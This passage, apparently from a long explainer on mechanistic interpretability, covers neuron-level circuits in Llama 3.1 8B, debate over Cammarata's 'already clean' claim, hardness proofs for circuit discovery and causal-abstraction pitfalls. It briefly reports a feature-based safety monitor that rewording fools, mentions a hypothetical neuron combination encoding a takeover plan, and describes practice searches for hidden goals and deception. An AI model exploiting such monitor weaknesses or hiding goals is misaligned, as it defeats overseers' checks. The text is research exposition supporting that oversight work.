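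Suppose a neuron's activations on "The keys to the cabinet" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. The simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the description "plural nouns", and 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 from "nouns". The correlation with the real activations is 0.97 for "plural nouns" and 0.79 for "nouns", so "plural nouns" is the better description.

Few neurons in GPT-2 XL got a description that scored well. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model by hand, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Gurnee and others, however, reported in 2023 that language models contain clean neurons as well as mixed ones.

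A low score also doesn't show whether the neuron responds to unrelated things, GPT-4 missed the pattern, or the simulator misapplied a good description.

### Neurons before and after the second matrix

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers tracing circuits had compared SAE features with the wrong numbers. They used the entries of the update that an MLP's second matrix produces, instead of the activations of the neurons that feed into that matrix. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, each of those entries is a weighted sum of 14,336 neuron activations, so it would be surprising if the entries were easy to interpret.

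Neurons differ from other directions in the space of activations because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, replacing negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we treat the original pair as an arrow and describe it using axes turned by 45 degrees, its entries are 1.41 and 0, and the same step leaves it unchanged. Because the result depends on the choice of axes, the nonlinear step can lead training to line up useful properties with individual neurons.

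The MLP's output has no such preferred axes. We could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would make the same predictions even though the output's entries would be different. Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if the architecture encourages features to line up with them. The neurons form a privileged basis, unlike the output entries. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons, so features could still overlap in them.

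### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Some had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which poses the same problem as "The keys to the cabinet". They measured how much higher the model scored the right verb form than the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested the choice on 40 others.

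To rank the neurons, they estimated how much each one contributed to this difference. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after the plural subject and 1 after the singular one, and the score difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The neuron's estimated contribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. In practice this rate changes as the activation goes from 1 to 3, so a common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points in between. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which calculates the rate once, in a simplified version of the model. Like the corrected copy behind an attribution graph, this version keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for the current text.

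They then kept the top-ranked neurons as the circuit $C$ and judged it by two measures:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Each $m$ is an average score difference. $m(M)$ is measured on the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is measured with every candidate neuron set to its average activation. $m(C)$ is measured with only the neurons outside the circuit set to their averages, and $m(\overline{C})$ with only those inside it.

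Suppose the difference is 5 in the whole model and 1 with every neuron set to its average. If it is 4.6 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If it is 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the job without it. Completeness would reveal components that take over when the circuit is ablated, like the backup name movers in GPT-2, which faithfulness alone could miss.

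Switching from the output entries to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as well, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both measures, matching SAE features. The neurons are also part of the model, so they introduce no reconstruction error. They did well even when Arora and colleagues ranked them without the paired sentences. This matters for ordinary text, where a researcher often can't construct a matching sentence that differs in just one respect.

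Two hundred is very few for a model with almost 460,000 neurons, and the count treats one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. But the attention heads kept running normally. In "The secretaries near the cars", only the heads can carry information from "secretaries" to "cars", so the neurons can't be the whole mechanism. (The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, included heads and left out the MLPs.) There are also far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

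### Dallas and Austin in single neurons

The researchers also gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large estimated contributions to the answer. They interpreted these neurons using descriptions from an automated system, which had written 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best allowed a simulator to predict the neuron's activations.

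From the 257, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching the groups of features in Claude's attribution graph, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. When they suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capitals of other states instead. Changing one neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

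This is good evidence that some neurons have an understandable role in the computation, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose these 23 for their descriptions. A neuron's description also didn't always match its group's label. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responded primarily to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responded to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

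### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata's essay makes a much broader claim, that most neurons have one main job and that researchers, including him, had misread them. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2020, he and other researchers presented a neuron in Google's image model InceptionV1 as a textbook case of polysemanticity because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

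He looked at the same pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old description, "cats and cars", gave no reason to expect a response to pool tables, but "V shape" does. Rounded shapes push the activation the other way, which also fits the new description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

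Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, and he and his colleagues thought the network was storing "car" in that combination for later neurons to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

His strongest evidence comes from training new versions of the model. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, not the arbitrary mixtures you would expect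 if networks combine unrelated things when they run short of neurons. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. These were image models, so the experiment doesn't show what a language model does when it runs short of neurons.

Cammarata's main explanation for the remaining mixtures is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated.

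Poor tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The blogger thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's cases, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the characters, he found "pr" words there too.

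These cases changed what Cammarata looks for in a neuron. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares neurons to control flow, the parts of a program that determine which instructions run next. He now thinks it is more useful to ask what a neuron lets through the network and what it blocks than whether it has a single meaning.

### Why 1.7% and 90% don't measure the same thing

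The essay's best-known figure is about poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, 3 and 2 give an activation of 6, while 3 and −2 give −6. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector to the residual stream, so the two poles can do different jobs. Arora and colleagues likewise mark each neuron in the Texas circuit with a plus or a minus.

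| Count | Model | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | About 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 | Neuron | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2 to 4% not yet understood |

As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Qwen3-32B is much larger and newer than GPT-2 XL, and counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure. If every neuron had one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, the share with a single job would be 0% counted by neuron and 100% counted by pole.

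The two GPT-2 XL figures are very far apart even though they describe the same model. Random variation in a sample of 500 would typically move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so most of the gap must come from better tools and from measuring something different. The 2023 project measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations. If a neuron was described as detecting "iy", the simulator would predict no activation on "do it yourself" and the score would fall, but the 2026 count could still class that neuron as having one main job with an offshoot.

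Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on where one draws the line, especially on how one treats weak activations. The *Titanic* neuron is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on people connected with him. When Cammarata examined smaller samples closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. But the model uses weak activations too, so an explanation that ignores them describes only part of what a neuron does. He presents the 90% as a rough indication, and says he found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

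### How loose can one meaning be?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

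An invented neuron in Hyperdimensional illustrates the difficulty, although the article uses it to support Cammarata. The neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated but all come from Italy. A real neuron might well work like this, but a person who is free to look for any connection between six things will often find one, even if it doesn't explain why the neuron responds to them.

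The risk is serious, since annotators in the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. A high share of seemingly meaningful neurons is therefore convincing only if random directions do clearly worse under the same rules. Writing the description before testing it on new inputs also helps. The V-shape description does well by this standard, because it accounts for the pool table and the rounded shapes as well as the cats and cars.

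Cammarata thinks exactly how many meanings a neuron has matters less than why they share it. If "diy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron because they are related, a researcher can follow the connection. There would be no connection to find if a network put two things together only because they rarely occur in the same text.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for explaining a model's response to a single text, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Superposition works well only if features that share neurons are rarely active together, so it also predicts that a neuron will seldom contribute two of them at once. The neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

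### How many neurons a model needs at once

Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Curt Tigges and coauthors, appeared in November. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes one of that paper's tests and extends it to 23 open models. The test keeps only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer at each token, sets the rest to zero, and measures how much the model's prediction error rises.

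Tigges and coauthors used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts (about 7.8%) raised the error by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise at 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons that stayed within it. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

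| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are far larger than the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit because that circuit only had to preserve the difference between two forms of a verb, while this test preserves the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. The test doesn't measure whether neurons are readable, since a model could use few neurons per token without any of them being readable. But even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect description, a full account of one token would involve about 286,000 of them.

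The 7.8% figure also leaves out the Qwen model's shared expert, which runs for every token and which Tigges and coauthors left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept under the original rule was about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

Neurons in experts look selective only among the tokens that the router sends them, where their strongest activations fall on a few distinct tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. A separate test of the 90% figure is planned.

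### Readable neurons and what they do together

Nanda's other objection would apply even if all the percentages were right. People may understand some of what each neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this. Head Topics reports that Nanda also wants explanations of how neurons connect to form circuits.

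The number of combinations makes this a hard problem. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form almost 900 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter for any particular behaviour, but we can't identify the ones that do from descriptions of single neurons.

Cammarata expects a model's size to help interpretation more than it hurts. Larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each understood neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. For the same reason, he thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to search it for one concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that nobody would know to look for. AI agents could do much of this work. This might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that idea highly speculative.

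Such a map would also need to be nearly complete before anyone could use it to rule something out. If 2 to 4% of the poles in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as in Qwen3-32B, that would be about 53,000 to 107,000 poles.

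## How much of a model can be explained: hardness proofs, rival explanations and untested designs

Better tools may not be enough to produce a nearly complete map of a large language model. Computer scientists have proved that no program can answer certain questions about every neural network, and that other questions can take impractically long to answer. Each proof concerns a precisely defined question, and its relevance to a real language model depends on how well the proof's assumptions fit that model.

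### Questions no program can always answer

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, studied a very simple recurrent language model. It has one hidden layer, with ReLU as its nonlinear step, and a softmax at the end. The model predicts each symbol of a string and finally an end marker, and the string's probability is the product of these predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that four questions about such models are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case:

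- Do the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, or does some probability go to text that never ends?
- Does any string have a probability above a given value?
- Do two networks give the same probability to every string?
- Could a network with at most a given number of hidden units compute exactly the same probabilities?

The proofs rely on a 1995 result that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. For the third question, whether two networks are equivalent, the proof uses a network that simulates an arbitrary program, one step per symbol. The network's alphabet has only one letter, and at each position the network gives that letter and the end marker a probability of 0.5 each. If the simulated program ever stops, the end marker gets 0.73 at that step. This network is equivalent to a trivial one that always predicts 0.5 only if the simulated program runs forever. A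 method that could always decide whether two networks are equivalent could therefore also decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The second question becomes decidable for networks whose probabilities do add up to 1. A program looking for a string with a probability above 0.1 can check strings one by one and stop once their total probability passes 0.9, since the remaining strings share less than 0.1. But no computable formula limits how long the most probable string can be. Even if the search covers only strings of moderate length, the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method always finds them quickly.

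Automata are much easier to work with. A program can quickly test whether two deterministic automata that assign probabilities are equivalent, which is one reason to extract an automaton from a network.

The undecidability proofs assume exact fractions with unlimited digits and texts of unlimited length. Real models store each activation in a fixed number of bits. A recurrent layer with 650 activations of 32 bits each has at most $2^{20,800}$ possible states, so it is a finite automaton. All four questions are therefore decidable in principle by a program that works through the states, but no computer could ever finish doing so.

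Undecidability also doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular network. For example, the two-unit network that checks for an even number of 1s is recurrent, but a three-row table describes it completely. The four questions are about a network's outputs on all possible texts, so someone who wants to know how a model chose "are" in one sentence doesn't need to answer any of them.

### The cost of finding a small circuit

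Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied questions closer to what researchers do with circuits. Their networks are stacks of ordinary neuron layers, like the MLPs in a transformer. A circuit is a subset of the neurons, and it is sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all the other neurons are removed.

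| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons for one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that works for every possible input | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, probably harder still |
| Find at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find a sufficient circuit for one input and one neuron it can't do without | Fast |
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast |

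Requiring the circuit to work for every input makes the problem harder because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. Checking it on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all inputs means ruling out any counterexample, and a network that takes just 100 yes-or-no values has $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

There are too many possible circuits to try them all. The verb-agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama contained about 200 of almost 460,000 neurons, and there are more than $10^{757}$ ways to choose 200 neurons from that many. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search is hard even in networks with few layers. Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size is also hard.

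The fourth task in the table is fast because the circuit is allowed to contain any number of unnecessary neurons. One method is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. In the earlier example, the output depends on the larger of A and B, and both are 3. Removing A changes nothing, but then removing B changes the output, so the search returns a circuit that contains only B. If the search had removed B first, it would have returned a circuit that contains only A.

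Adolfi and colleagues think this explains much about existing search programs. One well-known program removes components one by one, as long as the output changes little. It runs too fast to solve the hard problems in general, so it is more likely to find circuits of the easy kind. Such circuits may contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs the researchers didn't try.

But a worst-case proof shows only that no method is fast on all networks, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. Circuits in trained networks could still be easy to find, because the difficult cases could be artificial networks that encode a hard puzzle, unlike anything that training produces. The best-known NP-complete problem is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and programs for solving it often work well on practical examples. Researchers could translate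 the one-input tasks in the table into that problem and try those programs on circuits. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that helps the search, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Adolfi and colleagues also use a stricter definition than researchers usually do. Their sufficient circuit must reproduce the output exactly, while the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of a score difference. They leave open whether accepting an approximate output would make the search easier. Even a fast search would produce only a list of neurons, and someone would still have to work out what they do.

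### Guaranteed limits on a stand-in's error

More recently, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of small open models. Their paper, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, doesn't prove that explanation is impossible, despite its title. They reworded sentences and checked whether the same 20 features remained the most active. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one, so two sets of 20 with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

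For GPT-2's SAEs, the average feature overlap across layers was 0.37 when one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 when a language model rephrased the sentence. The overlap was higher for GPT-2's transcoders, at 0.79 and 0.54. In one example, a small change in wording changed the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture to features about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on these features would have blocked the original request and let the reworded one through.

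Tests like these can miss the worst rewording. Ladner and Althoff therefore took the whole region of activation space spanned by a set of reworded inputs and calculated a limit $\delta$ that holds everywhere in it. For a transcoder, the guarantee is

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the region}$$

The left side is the largest difference between any entry in the MLP's real output and the matching entry in the transcoder's imitation. For outputs of (1.0, 2.0) and (1.2, 1.5), it would be 0.5. The errors were substantial throughout GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Retraining one SAE to reduce its worst-case error lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%.

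Even then, the guarantee covered only two or three of the top 20 features. This is partly because the model changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-synonym replacements. If a model is that sensitive to wording, a faithful explanation has to change with the wording too. Each guarantee also covers only one layer, and Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine them into a guarantee for a whole model.

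### Two explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation of a model might pass every test. Some researchers find a circuit and then work out its algorithm. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for its variables in the model. They check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as patching the matching activations in the model. If it always does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the model.

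Suppose a small network checks whether a verb agrees with its subject. In one layer, neuron A is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and neuron B does the same for the verb. The next layer multiplies the two values and outputs "grammatical" if the product is 1.

| Text | A | B | A × B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are | 1 | 1 | 1 | grammatical |
| The keys is | 1 | −1 | −1 | ungrammatical |
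| The key are | −1 | 1 | −1 | ungrammatical |
| The key is | −1 | −1 | 1 | grammatical |

One researcher says that the layer stores whether the subject and verb are each singular or plural, and the network compares them later. To test this, she runs the network on "The keys are" and patches in A from "The key is". The activations become (−1, 1), and the network answers "ungrammatical", as it should for a singular subject and a plural verb.

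A colleague says the layer has already compared A and B and stores the result, $M = A \times B$. He translates the activations (A, B) into (M, B), patches M, and translates back with $A = M \times B$. On "The keys are", M and B are both 1. He replaces M with −1, its value on "The keys is", and translating back gives A = −1 and B = 1. The network outputs "ungrammatical", as he predicted.

Both predictions hold for all 16 combinations of a starting text and a text to patch from. But the colleague is wrong about where the comparison happens, because his translation does the multiplication one layer earlier than the network does.

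Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under a few conditions, if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. There must be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each possible output must be reachable from some activations in every layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

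These conditions are fairly mild. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from those activations, compute the algorithm's output for it, and choose new activations that produce the same output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. They prove that such a translation exists, but not that it could be learned from a limited number of examples.

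In their experiments, however, flexible translations were quite easy to learn. They tried to match an algorithm for a version of the indirect-object task to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With a small neural network as the translation, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

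In a smaller network, the choice of translation also changed where a variable seemed to be. With linear translations, two equality checks were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear translations gave a nearly perfect match in every layer.

Probing had run into the same problem when large probes learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes when researchers change a neuron or direction they fixed in advance. That advantage shrinks if they train a flexible translation to make the intervention succeed.

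### Restricting the translation and predicting new cases

Allowing only linear translations would solve the problem in the grammar example, but it could rule out correct explanations elsewhere. In the example, the four pairs of values for A and B are the corners of a square, and the two grammatical texts are at opposite corners. No single direction separates them from the ungrammatical texts, so a linear translation can't produce M. But models don't store everything along straight lines, as Claude's curve for counting characters shows, so a correct explanation may need a nonlinear translation. Allowing all nonlinear translations makes the test meaningless, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which ones to allow.

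Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) takes a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects and adds a neuron that affects nothing. A direction halfway between this neuron's axis and the direction for grammatical number can make an irrelevant property, such as the subject's gender, appear to control the verb.

Suppose the model represents number by −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the extra neuron is −3 for "the actress" and 3 for "the actor". The activations are (−1, −3) for "the actress" and (−1, 3) for "the actor". A researcher runs the model on "the actress" and patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1), from "the actor". This changes the sum of the two entries from −4 to 2 but keeps their difference at 2, so the new activations are (2, 0). The entry for number has gone from −1 to 2, so the model chooses a plural verb, although both subjects are singular.

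Patching only the extra neuron would expose the mistake, because it would change nothing. But in a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions are inactive. *Parasite Features* points out that real models often have such directions, which distinguish inputs by a property the model doesn't use.

Researchers can also judge an explanation by how well it predicts what happens on inputs that were not used to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that this matters more as the methods for locating variables become more powerful and so more likely to overfit. An explanation that uses units native to the way the system works should predict unseen cases better. This is a partial reason to prefer linear translations, though the right restriction may depend on the system and the task. In a good example of such a test, researchers studied the mechanism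 behind Claude's line breaks and used what they learned to find a character pair, "@@", that disrupted them.

Both explanations of the grammar network are correct for all four possible texts, so new inputs wouldn't distinguish them. Testing the layer with a linear probe does. If the layer already stored the result of the comparison in an easily usable form, the probe should be able to read that result, but it can't.

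Other researchers accept that several translations may fit and ask what these have in common. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares circuits using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a faint trace into a strong signal.

Explanations of very small networks have had to change too. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of networks trained on group operations, such as the clock-like addition discussed earlier or combining two reorderings of a list into one. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covers them. Barez and colleagues therefore treat even a carefully tested mechanism as the best current explanation, which researchers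 may replace if new evidence appears.

Two explanations of a circuit can differ and both be right, for example when one describes where its heads attend and the other describes what its weight matrices do. But the two accounts of the grammar network conflict, because they place the comparison in different layers.

### Recurrent successors and mixtures of experts

Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers that write one token after another, and some newer models work differently. Mamba and RWKV replace standard attention with a state that they update at each token, so they are in a sense modern recurrent networks. A single entry of such a state can be written, in simplified form, as

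$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

In Mamba, $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current input, so the model can choose what to keep and what to forget. If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is

$$h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3$$

Each token has its own term, as in an attention head's weighted average but not in an Elman network. If $a_2$ is 1 and $a_3$ is 0.5, half of the first token's contribution remains. Like attention weights, these factors don't show what a contribution means or whether the model uses it.

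Researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens, fact editing and circuit analysis to Mamba or RWKV, with varying success, according to Barez and colleagues. Some findings may carry over, since a recurrent network learned the same rotation method for clock-like addition as a transformer. Nobody has established how these recurrent models store and update information in their states, or whether those states show superposition. Tracing causes is harder when each state depends on the one before. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention, so information about a plural subject could reach the verb by either route, and blocking one might not stop it.

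In mixture-of-experts models, patching an activation in one layer may change which experts the routers in later layers choose. Suppose a router gives two experts scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and uses the higher one. A patch that lowers the first score to 0.8 brings in the other expert, with different neurons. If the output then changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is the information in the patch or the different neurons now running. They could hold the routers to their original choices, but then their experiment would not explain the routing. The number of possible routes is also huge, since a router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 410 trillion possible selections in a single layer.

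Diffusion language models produce tokens at several positions at once and revise them over many steps. Many methods in the preceding sections measure how a change affects the score of one next token, so they need rethinking for these models, which have no single next token.

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of writing the steps down. Written reasoning gives researchers something to test, although it doesn't always match what the model computed, as Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 showed. With hidden reasoning, researchers would have to start from the vectors, using tools such as the Jacobian lens, which miss part of what a model computes.

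### How complete should an explanation be?

Researchers disagree about whether they should try to explain a model completely. Barez and colleagues call this aim "Ambitious Interpretability". Its supporters want to reverse-engineer a model's algorithms well enough to predict what it will do. They argue that a partial explanation can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexamined part. They propose starting with loose measures of how faithful explanations are and tightening them as methods improve. Leo Gao, who set out this plan in 2025, says that current tools fall far short of this goal.

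Supporters of a pragmatic approach prefer to judge methods by whether they help with a specific task. For example, several teams have used different techniques to look for a hidden goal in a model, as practice for finding one that arises by itself. Such tests let researchers compare a sparse autoencoder with a probe or a simple prompt without first agreeing on what would count as a full explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after such comparisons. But success on a practice task may not carry over to the real problem. Steering vectors, for instance, often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to find them.

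A more basic doubt about explaining a network upwards from its neurons and circuits is that the network spreads information over many components, so any description simple enough for people to understand has to leave something out. Barez and colleagues say that nobody knows how much is lost, because measuring it would require already understanding the network. Someone who accepts this argument might start from a property such as honesty and look for a direction in the network's activations that predicts or controls it. Supporters of complete explanations can answer that such a direction gives little indication of when it will fail.

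Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can also take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger. Barez and colleagues note the argument that waiting for full understanding would delay useful systems and the experience gained from using them. They favour clearly defined practical thresholds for most uses, with stricter requirements where the stakes are high. They also say the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

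The disagreement depends partly on what someone wants to claim. A probe can help detect deception even if most of the model remains unexplained, but a claim that a model contains no mechanism for deception needs far more evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model was examined. For example, researchers who examined only the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores should report that they found no deception circuit among those, not that the model has none.
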